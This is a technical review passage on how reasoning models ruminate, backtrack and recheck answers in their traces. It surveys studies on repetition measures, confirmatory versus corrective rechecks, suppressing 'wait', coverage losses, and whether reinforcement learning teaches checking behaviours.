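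The new approach in cycle 2 was worth trying because it gave a different number, which showed that there was a mistake somewhere. Cycle 13 added very little because it produced 240 again, which is hardly evidence that 240 is correct if both calculations leave out the same seatings.

The label on cycle 20 is debatable. Marjanović and colleagues count it as a new way of setting up the problem, but it fixes Pierre's seat, as cycle 2 did. A stricter reader would count two approaches in this trace instead of three.

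### Measuring repetition

Two automatic measures avoid that judgement by looking only at the words. One is the proportion of five-word sequences in a trace that are repeats. The other, normalized entropy, measures how varied the vocabulary is:

$$\text{normalized entropy} = \frac{1}{\log_2 N}\sum_{w} p_w \log_2 \frac{1}{p_w}, \qquad p_w = \frac{n_w}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of words in the trace, $n_w$ is the number of times the word $w$ occurs, and the sum runs over the distinct words. The result is 1 if no word repeats and 0 if every word is the same. For the four words "wait wait half blue", the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the entropy is 1.5 bits and the normalized value is 1.5/2 = 0.75.

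On harder mathematics problems, R1's traces contained more repeated five-word sequences and had lower normalized entropy. Marjanović and colleagues interpret this as more rumination.

Length could produce some of the same trend. Harder problems get longer traces, and a longer text has more chances to repeat a phrase. Dividing by $\log_2 N$ doesn't fully correct for this. If word frequencies had an entropy of 8 bits at every length, the normalized value would be about 0.80 for 1,000 words and 0.60 for 10,000, with no change in how the model reasons. But length can't explain the whole trend, because repetition did not simply increase with trace length across the four tasks.

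Measures based on wording are also a poor guide to whether an approach is new. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people judge whether 80 pairs of correct solutions to mathematics problems used different approaches. Approaches counted as different if they differed meaningfully in mathematical tools, in how they set up the problem, or in viewpoint, such as coordinates instead of classical geometry. Standard measures of word overlap and similarity in meaning often disagreed with these judgements. Light rewording alone could make two solutions with the same approach score as less similar than two with different approaches. In a trace, the five-word measure would therefore miss reworded rumination, and it would rise when a new approach began by restating the problem.

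Another method is to have a language model group solutions by strategy. In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) did this for R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, counting each stretch of text that states an answer as a solution. On three sets of school mathematics problems, the reasoning models averaged 3.1 to 4.5 solutions per response, while two instruction-tuned models always gave one.

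When asked for 2 plus 3, QwQ gave 13 solutions in 901 tokens. GPT-4o sorted them into seven strategies, including counting objects, subtracting as a check, and converting the numbers to binary or Roman numerals. The solutions that introduced a new strategy took up 323 of those tokens, or 36%. Across the three problem sets, this share averaged between 62% and 71%.

Those averages overstate how many of the alternatives are new, because the first solution always counts as new. On the easiest problem set, QwQ's first solution took up about 39% of the response, and all new strategies, including the first, took up about 67%. Roughly speaking, then, a little under half of the text after the first solution used a new strategy. The second solution often rechecked the first by the same method. The third was more likely to use a different method, but new strategies became rarer again from the fourth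 solution onward.

The grouping was also generous in what it counted as new. Lee and colleagues searched for problems with at least three distinct approaches that a small model could carry out correctly. They found only 9 among the 1,319 problems in GSM8K, a grade-school set, compared with about a third of the MATH training problems and almost half of those in OlympiadBench, a harder set. Yet R1 averaged 4.3 solutions per GSM8K problem, and Chen, Xu and colleagues credited 62% of its text to new strategies. A model that keeps looking for alternatives on problems this easy will soon run out of substantially different ones, so most of what counts as new is probably closer to the Roman numerals example.

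### Revisions in right and wrong traces

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, studied when models revise their work and whether the revisions come in clusters. They sampled 100 traces from Qwen3-8B for each of the 60 problems in the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. The same model, with thinking off, then gave each line of each trace a confidence score for being a backtrack. They counted lines that scored above a threshold as backtracks, and grouped backtracks that began within 500 words of one another into bursts. The table uses the lower of their two middle ranges of thresholds and counts only bursts of two or more backtracks.

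| | 2024, right | 2024, wrong | 2025, right | 2025, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median length in words | 5,752 | 14,898 | 6,385 | 14,627 |
| Median position of first backtrack, in words | about 2,000 | about 3,000 | about 1,700 | about 2,500 |
| Chance that a line in the last twentieth is a backtrack | 4–5% | 21–25% | 3% | 13–15% |
| Bursts per trace | 1.8–1.9 | 4.7–4.8 | 2.1–2.3 | 4.4–4.5 |

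Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi conclude that traces with early, isolated repairs can still reach a right answer, while late and clustered revisions suggest that the reasoning is going wrong. Wrong traces also had more bursts for two other models, and on graduate-level science questions and Omni-MATH. The gap was smaller on the science questions, where traces are shorter.

The late revisions are the strongest part of this evidence because they are measured per line, so the greater length of wrong traces doesn't explain them. The number of bursts is less convincing, because wrong traces are about two and a half times as long. Dividing the median lengths by the average number of bursts gives roughly one burst per 3,000 words in both right and wrong traces. The first backtrack comes after fewer words in right traces, but later as a share of the trace, about a third of the way through a typical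 right trace from 2024 and a fifth of the way through a wrong one.

Line breaks can also inflate the number of backtracks in a burst. In one trace, Qwen3-8B writes that an equation has no solution, that this contradicts a theorem, and that the mistake must be in an earlier step. This takes four lines, so a single contradiction counts as four backtracks. The labels, which no human annotators checked, also don't record whether the model tries something new after it backtracks.

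Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, compared right and wrong traces with a cruder method, counting ten words and phrases that included "wait", "alternatively", "hmm" and "but". On competition mathematics, the 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 used them an average of 95 times in right traces and 352 times in wrong ones. Right traces usually also had longer stretches between these words, and Hassid and colleagues suggest this could mean that the model follows fewer paths more deeply. That would fit a trace with re-blooms and little rumination. However, the word "but" doesn't always introduce a new path, and a long gap between keywords could also be one long calculation.

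When they compared traces of similar length, correct traces still had fewer of the keywords in almost every case. The exception was the updated full-size R1, the strongest model they tested, on mathematics. *Know When to Stop* (2026) reports a similar result for explicit changes of strategy, such as "let me try another way", which were more than four times as common in incorrect traces.

Hard problems could explain much of this, as they could explain ThinkARM's link between exploration and wrong answers. Hassid and colleagues held the problem fixed by sampling 20 traces for every question and comparing the shortest and longest that finished. With the updated R1, the shortest trace was right on 83% of the mathematics questions and the longest on 59%. So longer traces are more often wrong even among attempts at the same problem. It doesn't follow that cutting a long trace short would help,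 since an attempt may run long because it went wrong early.

### Alternatives across several attempts

A model can also consider alternatives by writing several independent chains for the same question and voting among their answers, a method called *self-consistency*. Marjanović and colleagues suggest that reconstruction cycles might work as a sequential version of this. They add that the comparison is strained because voting needs varied attempts, and R1's cycles are often similar and sometimes repeat text word for word. It is also unclear how R1 chooses when its cycles disagree.

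Independence makes a considerable difference. If three separate chains each have a 70% chance of being right, and at most one wrong answer is available, the majority is right with probability

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784.$$

If the second and third attempts copy the first, the probability stays at 0.7 however many times the answer appears. Later cycles in a trace aren't always copies, but the model writes each one with all the earlier ones in its context.

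*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares independent attempts with chains of attempts in which the model sees one or more of its earlier solutions. Independent attempts did better in competition mathematics and coding. The paper considers three explanations: the voting step, the longer context, and reduced exploration after seeing earlier answers. It finds that reduced exploration seems to matter considerably. Each attempt in these chains was a whole solution with its own trace, so the result may not apply to cycles inside a single trace.

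Independent attempts repeat one another too. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), four models' first answers to a selection of mathematics problems contained 144 distinct strategies. A second run of every model raised the total to 167, and a third only to 177. Lee and colleagues also found limited variety in Qwen2.5-3B, a small base model that writes ordinary short solutions. On problems chosen because they allow at least three approaches, 16 correct solutions covered an average of 2.3 approaches.

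Branching inside a response doesn't guarantee variety either. *Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity* (2026) examines a model trained by reinforcement learning to split its reasoning into parallel paths. In 1,156 sets of paths, the paths mostly converged on the same approach. The reward depended only on the final answer, so training didn't reward the model for making the paths different.

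Trying different approaches does help when the model can carry them out. Lee and colleagues built sets of 16 solutions that followed either one approach or four. Majority voting with GPT-4o-mini was right on 65% of problems with one approach and 72% with four. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write three different approaches in a single response, and a copy to write one approach in three formats. On OlympiadBench, the model that varied its approach averaged 68% accuracy across its three answers, against 56% for the copy. The benefit was about 12 points on problems where the model could carry out the alternative approaches. On problems where alternatives existed but the model could not carry them out, the measured benefit was 3.5 points, and the true benefit could be zero.

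None of these studies compares the number of approaches in one long trace with the number in several short chains on the same problems. The numbers above come from different models, problems and judges, so they can't be used to tell which finds more. One clear advantage of separate chains is that an early mistake in one can't influence the others.

### Exploring more within a trace and solving fewer problems

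The range of problems that a model can solve over many attempts is its *coverage*. The usual measure is pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If a model makes $n$ attempts at problem $i$ and $c_i$ of them are right, the estimate over a set of $m$ problems is

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right].$$

The fraction in the brackets is the chance that $k$ attempts drawn from the $n$ are all wrong.

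Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@$k$ at the same time. Suppose a model solves each of two problems on 40% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 0.4 and its pass@10 is about 0.99. After training, it always solves one problem and never the other, so both measures are 0.5. Both could stay at 0.5 even if the trained model filled every trace with alternatives, as long as every approach it tried on the unsolved problem contained the same mistake.

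In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) trace such losses to "forks in the road", points in the training examples where several continuations look equally reasonable and the text gives no reason for the one it takes. They tested this with chains of simple sums in which two branches lead away from the start and only one reaches the target. When the training solutions ran forward from the start, pass@1 kept rising during training, but pass@$k$ for large $k$ rose and then fell. The model became highly confident in its choice of branch, even when it was wrong. When the solutions worked backward from the target, there was no choice to make and coverage stayed near perfect. Adding a short reason for each choice to the forward solutions also prevented the loss.

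The first word of a response can be a fork between a short chain and a long trace. In small models distilled from R1, Nguyen and colleagues found that starting with "Okay" tended to produce long text with backtracking, while "To" tended to produce a direct solution. By default, the models often used the less suitable approach. They reasoned at length about the capitals of countries, which lowered accuracy, and answered sums in unfamiliar number bases too directly.

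In another experiment, they fine-tuned two models of about half a billion and one billion parameters on worked mathematics solutions, and coverage again fell late in training. Making the models begin with different likely first words restored part of the lost coverage. The models could evidently still solve the problems in other ways, but ordinary sampling seldom produced those solutions.

A model could therefore explore more in each trace and still solve fewer distinct problems over many attempts, but Nguyen and colleagues don't show this happening. They measured coverage in very small models and didn't count exploration within those models' traces. A model can also use fewer approaches and solve more problems. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with reinforcement learning, the average number of approaches in 16 correct solutions fell from 2.3 to 1.8, while pass@32 on OlympiadBench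 rose from 60% to 64%.

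## How often rechecking changes the answer

Most rechecks in a long reasoning trace leave the answer unchanged. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tracked the answers that eight reasoning models proposed in their traces. Over 90% of the rechecks after a first answer were *confirmatory*, meaning the answer stayed the same. *Corrective* rechecks, which turned a wrong answer into a right one, usually made up less than 2%.

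Those figures don't by themselves show that rechecking is almost useless, because even a model that checked its work perfectly would mostly confirm its earlier answers.

### Following the answers through a trace

A *candidate answer* is a value that appears in a trace as a possible final answer. Kang and colleagues gave a language model the problem and the numbered lines of a trace, and had it list every line containing a candidate. A line counted if it stated an answer or left only a trivial step to reach one, such as taking a remainder. Lines that repeated an earlier answer also counted. A separate rule-based program then marked each candidate right or wrong.

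Comparing each candidate with the next gives five possible outcomes:

- A right answer stays right (confirmatory).
- A wrong answer stays the same (also confirmatory).
- A wrong answer becomes right (corrective).
- A wrong answer becomes a different wrong answer.
- A right answer becomes wrong.

All three rechecks in the robe trace are of the first kind. In the seating trace, R1 changes its answer from the correct 720 to an incorrect 240.

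The traces came from five mathematics benchmarks, with 3,427 traces per model. Four people reviewed 426 extracted candidates from 100 traces and accepted 94% of them. They saw only the lines the extractor had picked, so the 94% doesn't measure how many candidates the extractor missed. Changing the extraction model or its instructions hardly moved the typical position of the first candidate, which is somewhat reassuring.

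### What the rechecks added

The text after the first candidate took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. (The token counts that Kang and colleagues list for each benchmark give a somewhat lower range, about 15% to 41%.)

Other studies also found that models usually keep their first answer. Chen, Xu and colleagues found that when a response by QwQ-32B-Preview or R1 contained a right answer, the first solution already had it more than 92% of the time. The pattern also extends beyond mathematics. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) report that traces propose an answer about eight times each, but that about 87% of traces contain only one distinct answer.

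The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, one of the eight models. The last column comes from a separate experiment, described below, in which the model had to stop at its first candidate answer.

| | Candidates per trace | Tokens after first candidate | First candidate right | Final answer right | Effect of stopping at first candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 4.3 | 3,676 | 81.7% | 82.1% | −4.2 points |
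| AIME 2025 | 3.7 | 3,705 | 67.9% | 70.8% | −5.8 points |
| AMC | 5.8 | 3,472 | 91.6% | 92.8% | −3.0 points |
| OlympiadBench | 6.1 | 3,326 | 72.7% | 80.3% | −3.3 points |
| MATH-500 | 6.9 | 2,345 | 92.2% | 97.4% | −3.0 points |

Most of the improvement comes from two benchmarks. Averaged over the eight models, accuracy rose by about 6 points on OlympiadBench and 4 on MATH-500, but by less than 1 on AIME 2024 and AMC. Part of this difference could be an artefact of how answers are extracted. AIME answers are whole numbers, while many answers in OlympiadBench and MATH-500 are expressions, which are more likely to be extracted in a form that the marking program rejects. If a tidier version of the same answer appeared later, it would look like a correction.

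Rechecks were also more frequent on easier problems. Mistral's Magistral-Small averaged 9.3 candidates on MATH-500 and 3.9 on the much harder AIME 2024. Six of the eight models showed this pattern, all except gpt-oss-20b and a 7-billion-parameter distilled model. Chen, Xu and colleagues had found the same pattern within MATH-500, where R1 averaged 4.6 solutions on the two easiest levels and 3.9 on the two hardest.

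Kang and colleagues conclude that models do a poor job of matching their rechecking to a problem's difficulty. The token counts weaken this conclusion somewhat. Qwen3-8B used about 400 tokens per recheck on the easier MATH-500 and about 1,100 on the harder AIME 2024, so it used more tokens to recheck hard problems even though it rechecked them less often.

### How rare corrections add up

Suppose a model writes 100 traces with five candidate answers each, and 80 of the first candidates are right. The four later candidates in each trace are rechecks, for a total of 400. If four rechecks correct a wrong answer and one changes a right answer to a wrong one, accuracy rises from 80% to 83%, even though the net gain of three correct answers equals only 0.75% of the rechecks.

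The same relation holds generally. Every corrective recheck adds one right answer, every right-to-wrong recheck removes one, and the others make no difference. If the final answer matches the last candidate, the change in accuracy is therefore

$$\Delta A = \bar r\,(p_{\text{corrective}} - p_{\text{spoiling}}),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average number of rechecks per trace and the two $p$ terms are shares of all rechecks. In the example this gives 4 × (1% − 0.25%) = 3 points. Qwen3-8B averaged about 4.4 rechecks per trace and gained 3.5 points, so its net corrections were about 0.8% of rechecks. The tiny corrective share and the modest gain in accuracy are thus one finding, counted first per recheck and then per trace.

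Suppose the model in the example checked perfectly, fixing all 20 wrong answers at the first attempt. Accuracy would reach 100%, but only 20 of the 400 rechecks (5%) would correct an answer, and the other 95% would confirm right answers. A confirmatory share above 90% therefore mostly reflects how often the first answer is right and how often the model repeats itself.

The share of wrong first answers that end up right is a more useful measure. Qwen3-8B's first candidate was wrong 18.8% of the time on average across the benchmarks, and the text that followed lowered this error rate by 3.5 points, removing about 19% of the errors. Across the eight models, this share ranges from about 7% to 19%. That is a poor result for so much text, though some of the remaining errors must be on problems the model couldn't solve however long it checked.

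### Checks that the count misses

The method starts at the first candidate answer, so it misses any mistake the model catches before then. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) looked for such mistakes by mapping how each step in a trace relates to earlier ones, across 1,260 traces on mathematics, science and argumentation. Models checked intermediate steps 19.1 times per trace on average, and the final answer 6.1 times. When a model explicitly corrected an earlier step, the new version was more likely than the original to be valid and to contribute to a correct final answer.

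Language models did the mapping behind these counts, and they were only moderately good at identifying the links between steps (an F1 score of 0.65 against human annotation, where 1 is perfect). Even so, labelling errors alone probably don't explain a threefold difference. Most checking seems to happen in places the candidate method doesn't cover.

These earlier checks usually confirm the result too. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 classify rechecks of intermediate results, and 85% to 95% of them found no error. The share that led to corrections could therefore be larger than the 2% for final answers. The team also assembled about 10,000 rechecks for another purpose, and roughly 30% of those had found or fixed something. The share evidently depends a good deal on how researchers collect the examples.

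A confirmatory recheck can also be a real check, as when Gemini put −2 back into its quadratic equation. The candidate method gives that check the same label as R1's third rereading of "half that much". It also counts plain restatements of the answer as rechecks, which further raises the confirmatory share.

To tell real checks from empty ones, we need to know how often checks detect wrong answers. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this for ten models working as *terminal agents*, which carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. They rebuilt the computer's state at the point where each agent first had a complete solution, ran the official test on it, and compared the result with what the agent's own checks had found.

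The agents' checks flagged 61% of the wrong solutions and passed 90% of the right ones. A pass was still weak evidence that a solution was right, since only about half of the solutions that passed were. The agents repaired 49% of the errors they detected.

Accuracy rose by 25.4 points on average from the first solution to the last, several times the largest gain in the mathematics traces. The agents had more to fix, since the reported rates imply that only about three in ten first solutions were right. They also corrected a larger share of their wrong first solutions, a net of a little over a third. Running a program gives an agent new information from outside the model, which rechecking a sum inside a trace does not. The small gains after the first answer in the mathematics traces therefore don't hold for checking in general.

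### What happens when rechecks are removed

Counting corrections shows what changed after the first answer, but researchers have to cut the rechecks to learn what would have happened without them. Kang and colleagues trained a small model to spot candidate answers as Qwen3-8B wrote them, and ended each trace at the first one. This shortened traces by 29.9% on average and lowered accuracy by 3.8 points. They then used a second small model to predict, from the problem alone, whether rechecking would help. When they let Qwen3-8B continue to its third candidate on the problems predicted to benefit, the accuracy loss shrank to 2.9 points, and traces were still 24.5% shorter than normal.

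The average loss of 3.8 points from stopping early is close to the 3.5 points that Qwen3-8B gained after its first candidate. The two figures differ more on individual benchmarks. On AIME 2024, the text after the first candidate had added only 0.4 points, but stopping there lowered the score by 4.2. On OlympiadBench, it had added 7.6 points, and stopping lowered the score by 3.3. The small detector may sometimes have stopped the model on a hard problem before a real answer had appeared, and some of the apparent corrections on OlympiadBench may be the formatting artefact mentioned above. Chance also affects the AIME results, since each set has only 30 problems.

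In the stopping experiment, stopping at the first solution lowered accuracy on all five benchmarks, which counts against the view that rechecking does more harm than good. *FoE* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared first solutions with later ones in the same trace and concluded that the first is usually the best. Excluding cases in which both were right, 13.0% to 21.2% went from right to wrong, and only 0.9% to 7.1% went from wrong to right. If later solutions did that much net damage to final answers, stopping at the first one should have raised accuracy. The five benchmarks included AIME 2025, on which *FoE* had tested the same model. One possible explanation for the discrepancy is that a model can produce a bad later solution without adopting it.

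Long and colleagues let the trace continue but discouraged individual rechecks. When a small classifier detected that the model was about to recheck an intermediate result, the system inserted a sentence saying that no further checking was needed. Doing this at every detected recheck lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points, depending on the model.

They also tried a selective version, which looked up the 30 most similar rechecks in its stored collection and suppressed the new one only if more than 80% of those had been unnecessary. Average accuracy changed by +0.5, −0.9 and +0.6 points in the three models. Changes this small are hard to distinguish from zero, but the selective version did better than full suppression in all three.

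Blocking a single word has a similar effect. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, noticed that models often gave "Wait" a lower probability when it began a passage that affirmed what they had already written. They therefore blocked the word whenever its probability fell below a threshold. With the threshold they chose for each of five models, outputs became 8.4% to 18.7% shorter and accuracy changed by at most 0.7 points in either direction.

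Choosing the threshold separately for each model slightly overstates how well the method works. At a common threshold of 0.9, which blocks all but the most confident uses of "wait", all five models lost between 0.6 and 1.1 points. Liu and colleagues attribute such losses to removing some rechecks that the model needed.

| Intervention | Model | Change in length | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
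| Stop at the first candidate (Kang and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | −29.9% | −3.8 points |
| Stop at the first or third candidate (Kang and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | −24.5% | −2.9 points |
| Suppress every detected recheck (Long and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | −11.4% | −1.4 points |
| Suppress rechecks selectively (Long and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | −8.6% | +0.5 points |
| Block "wait" below a probability of 0.9 (Liu and colleagues) | Qwen3-32B | −8.4% | −0.6 points |

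Long and colleagues suggest that stopping early lowers accuracy more than suppressing rechecks does because it also removes changes of strategy, which they leave alone. But stopping early also removes far more text. On Qwen3-8B, stopping at the first candidate answer and suppressing every recheck each lower accuracy by a little over a tenth of a point for each 1% of length saved. Choosing which rechecks to drop seems to help.

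None of these methods removes all checking. A model that can't write "wait" can begin a recheck with another word, and Long and colleagues report that models sometimes start again after being told to move on. Removing every recheck could therefore lower scores more than the suppression experiments did. In most traces, then, the final answer does not depend on the rechecks, and the few where it does account for the lost points.

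### Why models recheck right answers

Models may recheck because a quick first guess disagrees with the answer they have worked out. Dang, Li and colleagues obtained such guesses in *The First Impression Problem* (2025) by making models answer without reasoning. Traces were at least 21% longer when the guess was further from the model's final answer. Dang, Li and colleagues also deleted the question from the context as soon as the model had produced a first answer. The rest of the trace became 31% to 53% shorter, and accuracy stayed about level or rose.

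The largest rise in accuracy, from 36.7% to 46.7% on AIME 2025, is only three more problems out of 30, and Dang and colleagues attribute such improvements largely to the model no longer getting stuck in loops. The evidence that the text gets shorter is stronger than the evidence that accuracy improves. If a model reconsiders whenever its quick guess disagrees with its worked answer, that would help explain why so many rechecks confirm the answer. The guesses are poor (R1's were right on only 3.3% of the AIME 2024 problems), so the model would mostly be reconsidering good work. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because quick guesses should be better on easy problems, and those get more rechecks.

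### What the measure can show about short chains

Short chains usually contain one candidate answer, as did those from the two instruction-tuned models that Chen, Xu and colleagues tested. Without a second candidate there are no rechecks to classify, so $\bar r = 0$ and the gain from rechecking is zero by definition, even if the model fixed a mistake partway through.

The accuracy of the first answer is easier to compare. On MATH-500, the ordinary model Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct used 593 tokens on average and got 86.8% right. Qwen3-8B wrote 2,522 tokens before its first candidate answer, which was right 92.2% of the time. The comparison is rough because Qwen3-8B is newer and much smaller, but it was already ahead before it began rechecking a final answer. This fits what Kang and colleagues found, that training on traces with more rechecks mainly improves the first answer.

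Researchers can also prompt a model to reconsider its answer. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, studied over a million traces from small Qwen2.5 and Llama models during reinforcement learning. The models seldom corrected their mistakes unprompted. They changed strategy partway through in only about 6% of traces, and those traces were generally less accurate. But when a model had been uncertain, asking it the question again with an added instruction to reconsider raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 8.4 points.

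## What training experiments show about checking and backtracking

Reinforcement learning builds on a model's own successful attempts, so it can't easily strengthen a habit the model never shows. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to explain why two models of the same size improved by very different amounts after identical training.

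### Two base models and one game

The two models were Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, both *base models*, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Each was trained on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models scored low at first, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%.

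Gandhi and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to look for four behaviours in the outputs: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backward from the target. Before training, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama, and its verification and backtracking increased as its scores rose. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters showed more of the behaviours than the smaller Llama, but it did not backtrack much.

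Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways, so Gandhi and colleagues tested the effect of giving Llama the behaviours. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write sets of example solutions that displayed chosen behaviours, then briefly fine-tuned the models on one set at a time before reinforcement learning, a step they call priming. Llama improved greatly after priming with examples that included backtracking, and matched or passed Qwen. It stayed at about 30% to 35% when primed with empty chains, or with meaningless placeholder tokens as long as the real examples, so extra length alone did not help.

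Llama did just as well when every example solution was wrong, as long as the examples contained the right behaviours. Llama presumably learned from the examples to try a combination, compare the result with the target and try again. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded right answers, could then correct the arithmetic.

The examples in the placeholder control contain no mathematics, so the control can't exclude the possibility that Llama might have benefited from any worked reasoning, with or without backtracking. Gandhi and colleagues largely ruled this out with a second experiment. They sorted mathematical web pages by whether the text showed the four behaviours, rewrote both groups in the same format, and gave Llama extra pretraining on one group or the other. Llama matched Qwen after training on the pages rich in the behaviours, but improved little after training on the others.

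Countdown suits this kind of search unusually well. Most attempts fail, and a model can tell immediately whether one worked by comparing the result with the target, which it can't do when answering a legal question.

Late in training, Qwen also stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and just tried combinations until one worked. Gandhi and colleagues call this implicit checking. The model was still rejecting wrong results, but a count of its verification sentences would have fallen, so such counts can be a poor measure of how much checking a model does.

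### The "aha moment"

DeepSeek's report of an "aha moment" in R1-Zero suggested that reinforcement learning could produce reflection by itself. The example in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the model, comes from a partly trained version solving

$$\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}} = x.$$

The model squares both sides and reaches a fourth-degree equation. It then writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts again. In the lines DeepSeek prints, the new attempt also begins by squaring both sides, so the excerpt shows the model starting over but not trying a new approach.

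DeepSeek also reports that the model suddenly began using the word "wait" more often during training. Because the training did not explicitly reward reflection, DeepSeek concluded that the model had developed its strategies on its own.

But DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that DeepSeek started from, already wrote this way some of the time. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, ran it on 500 competition mathematics questions and found a fair number of self-reflections, including "Aha!" and "wait". In a problem about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but the responses with reflections were not necessarily more accurate. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) also cites a replication in which self-reflection appeared before reinforcement learning began.

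The growth in R1-Zero's responses is also weaker evidence of learned reflection than it looks. DeepSeek used a method called GRPO, in which the model writes a group of responses to each question. Each response gets an advantage $A_i$, which measures how far its reward is above or below the group's average. Leaving out some technical limits on the size of each update, the training signal for each token is

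$$\frac{A_i}{|o_i|},$$

where $|o_i|$ is the length of the response. For a wrong response with an advantage of −1, this is −0.001 per token at 1,000 tokens but only −0.0001 at 10,000. Long wrong responses therefore get a weaker penalty per token than short ones, which can push the model towards failing at greater length. When Liu and colleagues removed the division by length, along with a second adjustment, wrong responses stopped getting steadily longer.

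A simpler explanation for one jump in R1-Zero's response length is that DeepSeek doubled the maximum to 65,536 tokens after about 8,200 training steps. Accuracy also jumped at that point.

### Where "wait" comes from

In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. They counted a model as using the word if "wait" appeared at least 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens in its output on MATH-500.

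| Training route | Models that write "wait" | Median uses per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from a base without the word | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, from a base without it | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Further training of a base that already writes it | 9 of 9 | 3.77 |
| Reinforcement learning on a model that already writes it | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |

The 18 models in the first row improved by a median of 42.9 percentage points. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, for instance, went from 10.8% to 91.4%, though the low starting score partly reflects the prompt format. It wrote "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens. Other common openers, such as "hmm" and "let me check", did not replace "wait".

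OLMo-3's developers released checkpoints from every stage of training. The word was almost absent after the main pretraining, but appeared about four times per 1,000 tokens after the next stage, which included reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate from 4.9 to 12.4. This fits what Liu and colleagues found in DeepSeek's base model, that reinforcement learning can make a habit learned from earlier text more frequent.

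Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 512 correct traces whose sentences opened with "Wait", then trained it with reinforcement learning. The word disappeared while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. The model did not need to write "wait" to improve, although it might have reconsidered using different words.

The word can still carry information. To test this, Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 partial solutions, some of them with an arithmetic error inserted, and recorded whether it wrote "wait" within the next two sentences:

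| | After an error | After correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% |

The trained model was better at telling errors from correct steps, but it also raised more false alarms. At these rates, if one step in 20 contained an error, only about 13% of the model's "waits" would follow an error. So a "wait" can be a real response to errors even if most "waits" lead the model to recheck and confirm a correct step.

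Counting words at least avoids relying on a language model's judgement. Kou and colleagues had people label 60 sentences from before and after OLMo-3's reinforcement learning, and those labels gave an estimated rise in the rate of revisions from 1.3% to 15.9%. One language model's labels for the same sentences showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, while a second judge's labels showed a rise. Gandhi and colleagues used a language model to count behaviours, so their evidence about which behaviours grew is less reliable than their accuracy results.

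### Learning when, or learning how

If base models can already check and backtrack, reinforcement learning might mainly teach them when to do it. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) tests this with hybrids of a base model and the reasoning model made from it.

They first used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's activations into separate features, to sort the reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result. For each category they then found a steering vector, a set of numbers that pushes the base model towards that behaviour when added to its activations. The hybrid writes a solution as follows:

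1. Both models predict the next token. If they agree, the hybrid writes it.
2. If they disagree, the autoencoder identifies which category is most active in the reasoning model.
3. The hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model's activations, and the base model writes the token.

The measure of success is the share of the accuracy gap that the hybrid closes:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning model} - \text{base}}.$$

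On MATH-500, the base model Qwen2.5-32B scored 61.1%, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B scored 95.8%, and the hybrid of the two scored 81.8%, closing about 60% of the gap. Across four models trained only by reinforcement learning and three sets of mathematics problems, the hybrids closed an average of 76% of the gap, with steering on only about 5% to 12% of tokens. Venhoff and colleagues also tested two pairs of models with the steered behaviour chosen at random. Those hybrids closed only 20% to 28% of the gap, so it matters which behaviour the vector induces.

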